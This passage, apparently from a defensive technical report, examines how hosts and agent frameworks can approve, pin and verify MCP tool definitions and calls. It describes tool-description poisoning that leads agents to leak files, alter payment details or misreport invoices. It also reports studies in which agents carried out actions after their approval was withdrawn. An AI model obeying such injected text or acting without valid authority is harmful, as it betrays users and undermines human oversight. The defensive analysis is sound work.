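LangChain responded to the first report by saying that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The strongest argument for this position is that developers need an adapter to deliver exactly what the server sent. If LangChain cut or rewrote descriptions, legitimate tools could stop working properly, and neither the supplier nor the developer would easily find out why.

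An approval step, however, can deliver the invoicing company's definition word for word or withhold the tool, so it doesn't need to alter anything. LangChain also does more than transport definitions, because `create_agent` builds the agent that presents them to the model. The argument is therefore a good defence of `MCPAdapter`, but it doesn't explain why `create_agent` accepts unreviewed tools.

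Shaikh and Montaruli read the reply as leaving validation to model suppliers, although the words they quote don't name anyone. That arrangement would be fragile, because resistance to poisoned descriptions varies enormously between models and, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, no supplier guarantees it by contract.

LangChain's second rejection concerned a function that skips checking a call's arguments against the tool's schema for all Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. LangChain could reasonably point out that the MCP specification makes servers responsible for validating their inputs. The check would also do little against a malicious supplier, who writes the schema and can make it as permissive as they like. But it would matter once someone had approved a tool. A reviewer might accept `get_invoice` because its only listed parameter is an invoice number, but unless the client or framework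 enforces the approved schema, nothing on the user's side ensures that later calls keep to it.

#### Review by the host

The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the protection against changed definitions is "host-side review of tool calls", not a notification that the attacker controls. They are right not to rely on notifications, since an attacker who secretly changes a tool has no reason to send one. The host is also the natural place for a review.

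A review of tool calls comes too late to keep the model from reading a changed definition. Instead of relying on notifications, the host could fetch the tool list itself and compare it with the version the user accepted.

It is also unclear in practice which program is the host. If a small company builds its assistant with LangChain, the company's own program is the host, and its developers have to build the review. But they may assume the framework already handles it.

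#### Servers as trusted configuration

Microsoft and deepset assume that whoever connects a server has chosen to trust it. deepset expects users to vet an outside MCP server as they would any other outside service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* provides the strongest support for this view. When a client starts a server as a program on the same machine, a malicious server can already run any code, so it could read the user's files without tricking a model.

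This argument is strong for a local server without a sandbox. It also applies to Shaikh and Montaruli's attack tests, because they ran their malicious server locally. A real attacker in that position would often have had easier ways to steal the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli did not vary the connection type, but they point out that a remote server sends the same poisoned text in the same format.

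The argument fails for remote servers. If the invoicing company runs its server on its own computers, it can't run code on the user's machine. Passing the server's description to the model unread therefore gives the company influence it would not otherwise have. The same is true of a local server in a well-built sandbox.

An MCP server also differs from a conventional outside service in that it supplies text that helps determine what the agent does next, including with tools from other suppliers. When a conventional service returns data, the developer's code determines what happens to it. A user who trusts an invoicing company to store invoices has not necessarily agreed to let it influence how the assistant sends mail.

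The MCP project has not settled how to establish trust in a server. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group is responsible for work on requirements for verifying that a server is what it claims to be before a client uses it. Meanwhile, deepset has promised to explain the implications of its position more clearly in Haystack's documentation. This should help developers who choose the servers themselves, but it will do little for someone who has never heard of Haystack and adds the invoicing server to a finished assistant.

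## Approval at the moment of the call, and what it misses

A framework that sends every tool description to the model without a person reading it first can still pause a tool call for approval before it runs. LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework and Agno all offer this pause, usually called "human-in-the-loop". The maintainers of the MCP SDK had the same safeguard in mind when they replied that hosts should review tool calls.

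### How a call pauses and resumes

Suppose the developer of the invoicing assistant wants a person to check outgoing mail and exports of the archive. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents an optional component that takes a list of the tools concerned:

```python
review = HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={"send_mail": True, "export_invoices": True}
)
```

A call then goes through six steps:

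1. The model proposes a call to `send_mail`, with the accountant's address and the text of invoice 2041.
2. The component compares the call with its list and finds `send_mail`, so the run pauses. The earlier call to `get_invoice` ran without a pause because that tool isn't listed.
3. LangChain saves the state of the run.
4. The application shows the reviewer the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The reviewer approves the call, edits it or rejects it.
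6. The application resumes the run. LangChain executes an approved or edited call. After a rejection, the model receives a message about the refusal instead of a result.

The rule can also depend on the arguments. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* includes a reimbursement tool that needs confirmation only for amounts above 1,000.

Editing lets the reviewer correct a wrong address without starting again, but LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. LangChain's fourth answer, `respond`, returns the reviewer's own text as if the tool had produced it. This suits a tool meant to ask the user something. If a reviewer used it to refuse an email, the model would receive a successful result, and the assistant might then report that the email had been sent.

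A refusal works better with a reason. Agno lets the reviewer attach a note to a refusal so that the model can look for another approach. The Spring AI playground, an application for building and testing tools, tells the model not to repeat a declined call for the same request, according to Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*.

Rejecting a single call can be awkward when the framework doesn't support it. In the Apple developer forum thread *What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, Ravi advised users of Apple's Foundation Models framework to put the approval step inside each tool's code. Another answer pointed to a listener that reacts to tool calls, but a participant objected that an error raised in the listener ends the agent's whole turn.

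### Saving the run while a person decides

A reviewer may take seconds or days to answer. If the agent's program keeps the pending call only in memory and restarts before the answer comes, it loses both the call and the conversation that led to it. LangChain therefore recommends a persistent store for production and an in-memory one only for testing.

Other frameworks handle long waits for approval differently. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the application can convert a paused run to text, store it in a database and load it later in a different process. Agno needs a database to resume a run by its ID, according to its *User Confirmation*. It can also keep a request as a database record until an administrator decides. Pydantic AI can end the run, and the application then starts a second run from the first run's messages and the reviewer's decisions, as Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*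 explains. Google's confirmation feature is experimental and doesn't work with two of ADK's session stores, `DatabaseSessionService` and `VertexAiSessionService`, which makes long waits harder to support.

The saved state can contain the application's own data, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. It also recommends storing a version number with the state, because models, prompts or tool definitions may change during a long wait. OpenAI recommends this for compatibility, but a changed tool definition can also affect security. If the invoicing company alters `export_invoices` over the weekend, an approval on Monday releases a call to a different tool from the one described to the model on Friday.

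Approval deadlines can fail without anyone noticing. AG2's approval function had a 30-second limit that never took effect, because the timer started only after the person had answered. AG2 fixed the limit and made indefinite waiting the default, so that calls wouldn't suddenly start failing when people were slow to respond. If a developer sets a deadline, a late answer no longer lets the call proceed. The Spring AI playground instead treats two minutes without an answer as a refusal.

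### Making sure that a call runs only once

When a run resumes, some of the code from before the pause may run again, including the rule that caused the pause. Suppose a LangChain rule requires approval for email only outside office hours. The model proposes an email at 8 p.m., and the reviewer rejects it at 9 the next morning. When the rule runs again, the email no longer needs approval, so LangChain sends it despite the rejection. LangChain tells developers that a rule must give the same result each time for the same call, so it can safely depend on the call's arguments but not on the time of day.

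A call can also run twice. By default, LangChain pauses once for all the calls listed in a turn, and the application answers them in order. In the newer per-call mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, each call has its own pause and ID. But if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time, which is harmless for a lookup but could send a payment twice.

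The OpenAI Agents SDK and Pydantic AI also tie each decision to a call's unique ID, so approving one email doesn't authorize another. The approved email could still be sent twice unless the application or the tool records which IDs have already run and refuses repeats.

### Six frameworks compared

The table shows what each framework passes to the application for review. The application may show the reviewer less.

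| Framework | Default setting | Unit approved | What the reviewer can see | Filtering before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | No pause unless the developer adds the component and lists the tool | One call | Tool name and arguments | Yes, in the application's own code |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No pause for function tools; a separate policy for MCP servers | One call, or one tool for the rest of the run | Agent name, tool name and arguments | Yes, for servers the application connects to itself |
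| Pydantic AI | No pause unless the developer marks the tool or wraps its toolset | One call | Tool name, validated arguments and optional notes | Yes, using the full definition |
| Google ADK | No pause unless the developer requires confirmation | One call | A message, with a form if needed | Not part of the confirmation feature |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No pause unless the developer requires approval | One call | The proposed call | Not part of the approval feature |
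| Agno | No pause unless the developer marks the tool | One call | Tool name and arguments | Not part of the confirmation feature |

In Microsoft's framework, the agent returns the approval request to the program that called it, and that program must obtain the answer and start a new run. The blog post *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* recommends the feature for actions that are hard to undo, such as charging a card.

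Developers copy sample code, so how it handles approval matters. Microsoft turns approval off in one of its samples for brevity and tells developers in a comment to require it in production. Pressing Enter without typing anything approves the call in one of Agno's samples but rejects it in OpenAI's Python sample.

A list of tool names also doesn't cover tools that a supplier adds later. If the invoicing company adds `delete_invoices`, the LangChain component shown above will let the agent call it without pausing for approval. Pydantic's *Toolsets* describes a safer alternative, a wrapper that requires approval for every call to any tool in a set unless the developer supplies a narrower rule.

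#### Filters that could support discovery-time approval

Some of these frameworks also let the developer withhold tools from the model. OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* describes filters that accept either a list of names or a function that decides for each tool. A list of names would still admit a tool whose description had changed. The filters apply to connections that the application manages itself. With OpenAI's hosted option, OpenAI's infrastructure lists and calls the tools, so the application's code never handles the tool list. The application can still require approval for calls, but by then the model already has the list.

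Pydantic AI offers the most control. When an application registers an MCP server directly, it gives up its chance to inspect the tools first, but a filter can restore that chance:

```python
reviewed = invoice_tools.filtered(
    lambda context, definition: is_approved(definition)
)
```

As in the LangChain example, the developer would have to write `is_approved`. Pydantic AI runs the filter before every step and passes it each tool's complete definition. If `is_approved` compared each definition with a stored copy, it could withhold any tool whose definition had changed, even in the middle of a run.

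A second Pydantic AI wrapper can replace the supplier's description with the developer's own, so the model would read the developer's description of `export_invoices` instead of the invoicing company's. But Pydantic's example leaves the input schema unchanged, and a schema can also contain descriptive text. A developer who replaces only the main description may therefore leave some of the supplier's words in the context.

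Microsoft recommends an allow-list, `allowed_tools`, for its hosted Foundry Agent Service. Developers should check that such a list removes tool definitions from the context, since OpenAI's setting of the same name leaves them there.

These filters provide much of the mechanism for approving tools at discovery. However, they are optional, and a filter on tool names can run without anyone having read the tools' descriptions.

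### Prompts to trust a whole server

Coding applications such as Claude Code and VS Code can ask the user to trust a server as a whole. One approval then covers many tools, possibly including tools that the supplier adds later. Whether the prompt amounts to discovery-time approval depends on when it appears and what it shows.

Approval can also come before the application starts or contacts the server, as it does with consent prompts for one-click installation. If the user refuses, none of the server's text reaches the model. But the user has to judge a command or an address, and perhaps a company's reputation, without seeing any tool definitions.

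A later prompt could show the definitions after the application has fetched the tool list but before it passes the list to the model. An application could use both prompts, asking first whether to start the server and then whether to accept its tools. A trust prompt that doesn't display the definitions shouldn't count as a review of them, even if it appears early enough to keep them from the model. A prompt that appears after the model has read the definitions can still prevent calls, but it has the same limits as call-time approval.

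### When the server asks for confirmation

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a call, through a multi-round-trip request. The client sends the call, and the server replies with the result type `input_required` and a question. The client obtains the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Earlier versions needed a connection to stay open while the user decided.

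An honest supplier can use this to prevent serious mistakes. Supabase, which offers databases through MCP, plans to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to ask before running a query that would delete data. The price may be available only from the server, so a host that showed only the call's arguments couldn't give the same warning.

The user can't tell much from the server's question about whether the server is trustworthy. A malicious server can skip the question, or word it so that exporting the whole archive sounds routine. The server has also received the arguments by the time it asks, so if they contain a stolen file, the user can't get the file back by declining.

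Even a clear refusal may have no effect. LangChain passes the answer to the server, which "decides how the tool call finishes", according to LangChain's guide to Model Context Protocol tools. The invoicing company's server could receive a "no" and carry out the export anyway. Resuming after the answer also reruns the tool from the beginning, so even an honest supplier must make sure any work done before the question is safe to repeat.

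Users may also confuse the server's questions with the application's own approval requests, since LangChain pauses the run for both. In per-call mode, LangChain labels the approval requests `tool_approval`, so an application can display them differently. It would be sensible to do so and to show the server's name beside each of its questions.

The Spring AI Community developers think users can't rely on an outside server to implement approval. Their playground can route an outside tool through its own built-in server, which asks the user before contacting the supplier. If the application making the call can't display the question, the playground refuses the call. The question is the same kind of MCP message as before, but it comes from software on the user's side, which can enforce the answer.

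### Whether reviewing calls is enough

A person who reviews tool calls can spot a wrong recipient whether it came from a poisoned tool description, a malicious web page or a mistake by the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results give an idea of how many attacks such a review could catch. In 1,067 of their 2,113 successful attacks, the attacker's address appeared in a call to a malicious tool, and in another 742 it must have appeared in a call to a trusted web tool:

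(1,067 + 742) / 2,113 = 85.6%

In these cases, a person reviewing every call in full could have seen an address that had nothing to do with the task. The figure is an upper limit on how many attacks people could catch from this kind of clue, not an estimate of how many they would stop. The study had no reviewers, and a real attacker could choose an address that looked like the supplier's.

The reviewer would also have to see every call that could leak data. A developer who required approval only for mail and web requests would miss the 1,067 cases in which the malicious server's own tools received the data. Read-only tools are often exempt from approval, and a sample in OpenAI's documentation automatically approves one called `read_project_metadata`. But when an outside company runs the server, even a read request sends that company whatever the model puts in the arguments. The approval prompt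 must also show the whole call. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, Cursor asked for confirmation but didn't show the stolen key.

A person who reviewed every call could still miss problems. None of the six approval features is designed to show which tool description prompted a call. Suppose text in the definition of `export_invoices` leads the model to change the bank account number in an email to the accountant. The recipient is correct, the email tool belongs to the assistant, and the user asked for the email. The reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the number with the original invoice.

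Rejecting the mail would still leave its cause, the tool definition, in the context, where it could influence the next attempt or a call to another tool. To end that influence, the host would have to remove the definition and probably restart the conversation, because the model's earlier messages might already reflect it.

Some harm involves no suspicious call. A poisoned tool description could lead the assistant to tell the user that an unpaid invoice has been settled, or to skip a check it would normally make. Call-time approval can't prevent either, but withholding the tool's definition from the assistant would.

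A host could improve its approval requests by listing the outside suppliers whose tool definitions are in the context. The person approving `send_mail` would then know that the invoicing company's text might have influenced the call, though not whether it had. The attention scores that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured could offer a clue, but an application that uses a model through its provider's API usually has no access to these internal scores.

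## What an approval must record and when it lapses

A host that withholds tool definitions until someone approves them has to record each decision and check whether it still applies whenever the server sends its tool list again. Recording too little can let a different tool through on an old approval, while tying approval to irrelevant details will make the host keep asking people about a tool they have already accepted.

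### The grant

A grant is the stored record of an approval. MCP doesn't define one, so the format below is invented. The example records an approval of `export_invoices`, and `h1` stands for a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the text of the tool's definition.

```json
{
  "approvedBy": "maria@firm.example",
  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "server": "https://mcp.invoicing.example",
  "tool": "export_invoices",
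  "definitionHash": "h1",
  "uses": { "showToModel": true, "call": "ask each time" },
  "expires": "2026-12-31"
}
```

Each field prevents a different mistake:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Approving person | Nobody knows whom to ask about the decision, or which grants to review if that person had no authority to give them |
| Agent | An approval meant for an assistant that only reads invoices also applies to one that can send mail |
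| Server identity | Another supplier's tool of the same name inherits the approval |
| Tool name | The host can't tell an edited tool from a new one |
| Hash of the whole definition | The supplier can rewrite the description and keep the approval |
| Permitted uses | Permission to show the tool to the model becomes permission to run it without asking |
| Expiry | An approval given for one audit still applies years later |

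Server identity is the hardest field to fill in because a server's name isn't a reliable identifier. For a remote server, the host can record the address it connects to over an authenticated connection. For a local server, it can record the exact command and the package version. Model Context Protocol already has a similar rule for login credentials, which clients must store under the authorization server that issued them and may not reuse with another.

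The hash has to cover the whole definition, not only the description. A Model Context Protocol definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, and its input schema can describe each parameter. Annotations can affect later approvals. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggested that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, and ask for confirmation if the server marks it as destructive. If the hash left out annotations, the supplier could change a tool's mark from destructive to read-only and remove the confirmation step without triggering a new review.

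The "uses" field connects discovery-time approval with call-time approval. Maria has let the model read the definition of `export_invoices`, but she still wants to see each export before it runs. She might let the model call `get_invoice` without asking her each time.

An approval tied only to a name can remain valid after what the reviewer saw has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which an agent product's approval either didn't cover what the product executed or remained valid after a relevant change.

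### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing the hash of an approved definition so that the host can detect any later change. The same JSON data can arrive with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, either of which would change the hash. The host must therefore convert the definition to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data, before hashing it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, recommend a deterministic format such as JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. JCS sorts the fields of each object by name, removes optional spaces and writes numbers in a standard way.

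The check itself is short:

```python
def may_expose(definition, agent, server, now):
    grant = find_grant(agent, server, definition["name"])
    if grant is None or grant.revoked or now >= grant.expires:
        return False
    if not grant.uses["showToModel"]:
        return False
    return sha256(canonical(definition)) == grant.definition_hash
```

The host exposes the tool only if the function returns `True`. If the grant store is unavailable or the definition can't be put into canonical form, the host should fail closed by withholding the tool.

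When Maria approved `export_invoices`, its canonical form was:

```json
{"description":"Export all invoices to a file and return a link","inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"export_invoices"}
```

The host hashed this text and stored the result as `h1`. The next day, the server sends the same definition with its fields in a different order:

```json
{
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object" },
  "name": "export_invoices",
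  "description": "Export all invoices to a file and return a link"
}
```

Sorting the fields produces exactly the same canonical text, so the hash is again `h1` and the tool stays available. A week later, the supplier changes the sentence in the description:

```json
{"description":"Export all invoices to a file and return a public link","inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"export_invoices"}
```

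The new hash, `h2`, doesn't match, so the approval lapses and the model never receives the new sentence. Only one word changed, but Maria may well object to a public link to the company's invoices.

The hash alone can't show what changed, because nobody can reconstruct the old text from it. The host should keep a copy of the approved definition and display it beside the new one. It should also hash each tool separately. With one hash for the server's entire list, an edit to `export_invoices` would also suspend `get_invoice`.

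The host must check all the conditions against the same grant. Suppose Maria's approval of the old definition is still live. A colleague approved the new definition and then withdrew the approval. A careless program might ask whether any live grant exists for the tool, and separately whether any grant matches the new hash. Both answers are yes, although no live grant covers the new definition. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. In symbols, where *g* and *g*′ are grants and *h* is the current hash, the correct check is

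∃*g* [live(*g*) ∧ hash(*g*) = *h*]

and the faulty one is

∃*g* live(*g*) ∧ ∃*g*′ hash(*g*′) = *h*

### From found to lapsed

At any moment, a definition is in one of six states, and only in the "exposed" state can the model read it:

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The client receives a definition | Found |
| Found | The host finds a valid grant with the same hash | Approved |
| Found | The host finds no valid grant and asks for a decision | Pending |
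| Pending | The reviewer accepts the definition | Approved |
| Pending | The reviewer refuses it | Denied |
| Pending | The server changes the definition before the reviewer answers | Found |
| Approved | The host puts the definition into the model's context | Exposed |
| Exposed | The session ends | Approved |
| Approved or exposed | The hash changes, the grant expires or someone revokes it | Lapsed |
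| Lapsed | The host asks for a new decision | Pending |
| Denied | Someone on the user's side reopens the case | Pending |

A tool's definition can change while a reviewer is reading it, so the host must store the hash of the text it displayed. If the host fetched and hashed the definition again when the reviewer clicked "approve", it could record consent to a version the reviewer had never seen.

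A denial should cover more than an approval does. If it applied only to one hash, a supplier could keep making trivial edits and have the host ask again until someone approved the tool. Attaching the denial to the server and tool name prevents this, but a supplier who fixes a real problem then has to persuade someone to reconsider the denial.

When the approval for an exposed tool lapses, the host should leave the tool's definition out of the next model request and refuse calls to it. If the supplier has only just changed the definition, the model has read nothing that Maria didn't approve. If she revokes the grant because the approved text turns out to be malicious, the host should also restart the conversation.

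### How the host learns of a change

Pinning detects a change only when the host fetches the tool list again. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a notice from the server or the expiry of the cached list's time limit can prompt the client to do so.

To learn when the tool list changes, the client opens a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for notices of those changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server replies with the types of notice it agrees to send, which may not include tool list changes. A client that reconnects to a local server has to subscribe again. The notice doesn't include the new definitions, so the client has to request the list to get them.

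Clients don't always act on these notices. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP*, a user who wanted new tools to appear sooner complained that Cursor's command-line program ignored the notices and fetched the tool list again only after a session restart. This has mixed effects on security, because the model never receives an unapproved description but can keep calling a tool whose definition has changed.

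The time limit covers servers that send no notices. Every `tools/list` reply must now include a field called `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives the rule as

now < *t*<sub>received</sub> + `ttlMs`

The invoicing server's limit is five minutes. If the client receives the list at 9:00 and the supplier edits `export_invoices` at 9:02 without sending a notice, the client may use the old list until 9:05. After that, the client should fetch a new list when it next needs one, which could be at 11:30, rather than in the background. A notice makes the cached list stale immediately.

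During this gap, the model reads only the approved text, but its calls go to a server that may now treat them differently. A host can narrow the gap by bypassing the cache and fetching the list just before a sensitive call. It can't close the gap, because the supplier could change the tool again a moment later and a `tools/call` request doesn't include the version of the definition the model read.

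The server chooses the time limit, which is only a hint. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal that introduced it, explains that a client can't learn from notices alone whether a list changes once a day or once a second. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, servers built with the Python software kit set the limit to zero by default, and clients are free to ignore it. A malicious supplier could set the limit to a month, but a cautious host can set its own maximum.

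A cached tool list and a grant expire independently. When the list goes stale, the client fetches it again, and an unchanged definition needs no new decision. Someone has to decide again once the grant expires, even if the list is fresh. If a fetch fails, Model Context Protocol allows the client to continue with the stale list, but using it shouldn't extend an expired grant.

A server can also mark its list as "public", which lets a shared gateway store it and give it to any user. Sharing the list saves network traffic, but each user's host still has to check its own grants.

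#### Server upgrades

If each tool has its own hash, an upgrade affects only the tools that changed. Suppose the invoicing company adds `delete_invoices` and rewrites the description of `export_invoices`. Then `delete_invoices` is treated as newly discovered, the approval for `export_invoices` lapses, and the other two tools remain available.

Large services often upgrade one machine at a time. Model Context Protocol explains that the new version of MCP lets any request go to any copy of a server. During an upgrade, a client could therefore receive the new definition and then the old one a minute later. The host could store grants for both versions for a few days, but that also allows the supplier to go back to the old definition, so the host should delete the old grant once the upgrade is complete.

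### What a matching hash doesn't tell the host

Pinning preserves an approval even if it was a mistake, so it depends on the quality of the first review. If a reviewer approves a malicious definition, the host will keep exposing the same malicious text. The reviewer can use software to scan the text for suspicious instructions, but the hash doesn't help with that check.

The hash also covers only the tool definition that the server sends. The invoicing company can change the code behind `export_invoices` on its own computers, for instance to keep a copy of each file, without altering the definition. For a local server, the host can hash the program file as well, but that hash does not cover any outside service the program calls. Pinning also does not cover the results of calls, which enter the model's context and may contain new instructions each time.

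If an approval lapses whenever a tool's description changes, the main practical problem is frequent requests to re-approve harmless edits. An assistant with 40 tools whose suppliers edit each description four times a year would generate 160 requests a year, or about three a week, even if every edit only fixed a spelling mistake. A supplier who puts the current date in a description would cause a request every day.

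The host can reduce this burden by showing only the differences and grouping all of a server's changes into one request. Leaving supposedly cosmetic fields out of the hash is riskier, since the host would have to be sure they never reach the model or influence a later approval. Ignoring small wording differences is riskier still, as the word "public" in the example shows.

An expiry date can limit some of the damage from changes that the hash can't detect. If the invoicing company is sold and the new owner changes what its server does with the data, the tool definitions may stay the same for years. With a yearly expiry, someone at least has to consider whether they still trust the supplier. Expiry also adds approval requests, so a short period makes most sense for tools that can do serious harm.

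### ETDI and signed definitions

Pinning shows that a definition has not changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that adds this information. The supplier puts a version number and a list of required permissions in each definition and signs it with a private key. Clients check the signature with the supplier's public key, which they obtain from a trusted source. Any change to the definition then requires a new signed version.

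A client that supports ETDI checks a definition before the user or the model sees it:

1. It checks the signature with the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If it has no earlier approval for the tool, it asks the user.
3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the hashes and asks again if they differ.
4. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
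5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning, and the host's policy determines whether to allow the tool.
6. After approval, it stores the tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions.

If a tool definition's hash changes but its version number doesn't, the simplified code in the paper logs the change as tampering. But by then the signature has already passed the check, so whoever made the change had the supplier's key. Most likely the supplier edited the definition without raising the version number, or someone stole the key.

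In the simplified code, when the client receives an older version of a tool definition, it logs a warning and stores that version as approved without asking the user, unless the developer adds a stricter policy. Because old definitions still have valid signatures, an attacker could offer a version that the supplier had withdrawn because of a flaw. Blocking older versions by default would be safer.

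#### The role of OAuth

In a second variant, ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. An identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues a token that names the tool and its version and lists its scopes, the kinds of access the tool may have. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, so it does not have to manage a separate key for each supplier. The provider can revoke a token if a supplier is compromised.

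Scopes can also limit harm in a way that a signature can't. If the invoicing tool's token allows it to read invoices but not delete them, the service that holds the invoices can reject a deletion regardless of the tool's definition. This works only if that service checks the token and isn't under the attacker's control.

#### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the supplier's private key signed the definition and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the description is true or that the tool is harmless, because a supplier can validly sign a definition that contains hidden instructions to the model.

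Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean a malicious tool posing as a trusted one, and they claim that ETDI counters it. Signatures defend well against that kind of impersonation, but they do much less against the attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, where the malicious server could have signed its own definitions.

A signature also can't show what code a remote server runs. In one of the paper's examples, after a wallpaper tool gains the user's trust, its supplier changes the server code to search the user's documents but keeps the tool's name and version number. If the supplier kept sending the old signed definition, that definition would pass every ETDI check. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts. The hash would reveal changes to the contract, which is useful if the supplier is honest,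 but a dishonest supplier could change what the code does without changing the contract.

The paper supports ETDI with arguments and a prototype but does not test it against attacks. It also acknowledges that suppliers and clients would both have to adopt the extension, and that someone would have to manage the keys. More than a year later, the MCP specification's list of fields for a tool definition includes neither a version nor a signature. Pinning definitions is the more practical starting point because a host can do it without help from suppliers.

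### Binding an approval to one call

Maria's grant lets the model read about `export_invoices`, but she wants to approve each export. That second approval needs its own record because the agent might run a different call from the one a person approved.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing protection consent integrity. A trusted program outside the agent should intercept the actual call, show it to the reviewer and store a hash of its canonical form. The program should refuse to run anything with a different hash under that approval. The agent's own summary may appear on the screen, but only if it is labeled untrusted. The reviewer must answer through a channel that the agent can't alter or operate.

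For an MCP call, the host could include the hash of the tool's definition in the hash of the action:

*a* = SHA-256(canonical(server, tool, arguments, *h*, call ID))

If the supplier changes the definition while an export is waiting for approval, the new *h* produces a different *a*, and the approval no longer releases the call. The host must also refuse to run the same call ID twice.

Weng built a prototype that analyses shell commands, the text commands coding agents use to control a computer, and binds approvals to them. Weng assumes that no command can bypass the program and that the approval channel is secure. On 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, so each of those harmless commands would trigger a prompt. Comparing hashes is much easier than showing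 people an action in a form that reveals its risks. MCP calls are more structured than shell commands, but a structured call to a remote tool still doesn't reveal what the server's code will do.

#### When the same call has a different effect

Even an identical call can have a different effect later. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. `export_invoices` takes no arguments, so its calls differ only in their IDs. If Maria approves an export on Friday and a colleague adds a confidential invoice before the export runs on Monday, it will include an invoice she never considered.

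The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that simulates a risky action before running it so that the user can approve its effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a related system, EffectMatch, in which the application lists the objects a task may change, the permitted changes and the data that must stay the same. After the user or a policy confirms the list, EffectMatch turns it into a single-use right to make those changes. In the paper's experiments on independent approval, the researchers wrote the task specifications by hand. Doing so for every tool would take considerable work. With a remote supplier's tool, the host would also need the supplier's cooperation to simulate a call or inspect its effects.

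Santos-Grueiro suggests checking authority at the moment an action takes permanent effect. The service that makes the change must find one complete justification for it. The approval must still be live and cover exactly this change, the facts behind it must still hold, any required earlier steps must be finished, and nobody may have cancelled that part of the task. The study tested whether agents would notice by themselves when something changed. Their instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model and condition, the researchers withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The table shows how often the agent completed the task anyway, without valid authority:

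| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs in which its provider's safety filter refused the request. Without a signal, the agents could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes, so the first column partly reflects missing information. They could have discovered the other 14 with their ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. Telling the agent about a change clearly helps, at least with the stronger models, and a host shouldn't rely on the agent to look for one.

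A check in software doesn't depend on the agent's attention. In tests with LangChain's approval feature, the added check refused 28 changes that LangChain alone applied without valid authority. In separate speed tests, it added less than a millisecond on average over a simpler, direct authorization check, and a complete action took 47 to 57 milliseconds. LangChain's component doesn't look up the approval again when the tool runs, whereas the OpenAI Agents SDK looks for a decision that matches both the call ID and a fingerprint of the arguments.

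This method requires a trustworthy service where the change happens. The assistant's own mail tool could be that service for `send_mail`, but the invoicing company's server can't be for `export_invoices` if Maria is worried about the company itself. In that case, the last point she controls is just before the client sends the call.

#### Revoking an approval during a call

Revoking a grant is simple when no call is running, because the host marks the grant as revoked and the next check fails. A call that has already started is harder to stop. *Lingering Authority*, as cited in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), requires a call that the system permitted before the revocation either to take effect before the revocation does or to pass another permission check immediately before its effect.

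When one service stores approvals and another makes the change, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, a permit that works once and soon expires. It can remain valid after someone revokes the original approval. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within *ε* seconds, the change can happen at most

*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, Maria could revoke an approval and still see the action go through up to 32 seconds after that service issued the permit. A shorter reservation reduces the delay, but more legitimate actions will then fail because their permits expire before the service can use them.

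## Deciding by rule: allowlists, policies and scanners

Maria approved `export_invoices` by reading its definition. A company with hundreds of tools may want software to make most of these decisions, and there are three common ways to do it:

| Decider | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Server, tool name and, ideally, the definition's hash | Has someone put this tool on the list? | Expose or withhold |
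| Attribute policy | Facts about the user, the agent and the tool | Do the facts meet the policy's conditions? | Expose or withhold |
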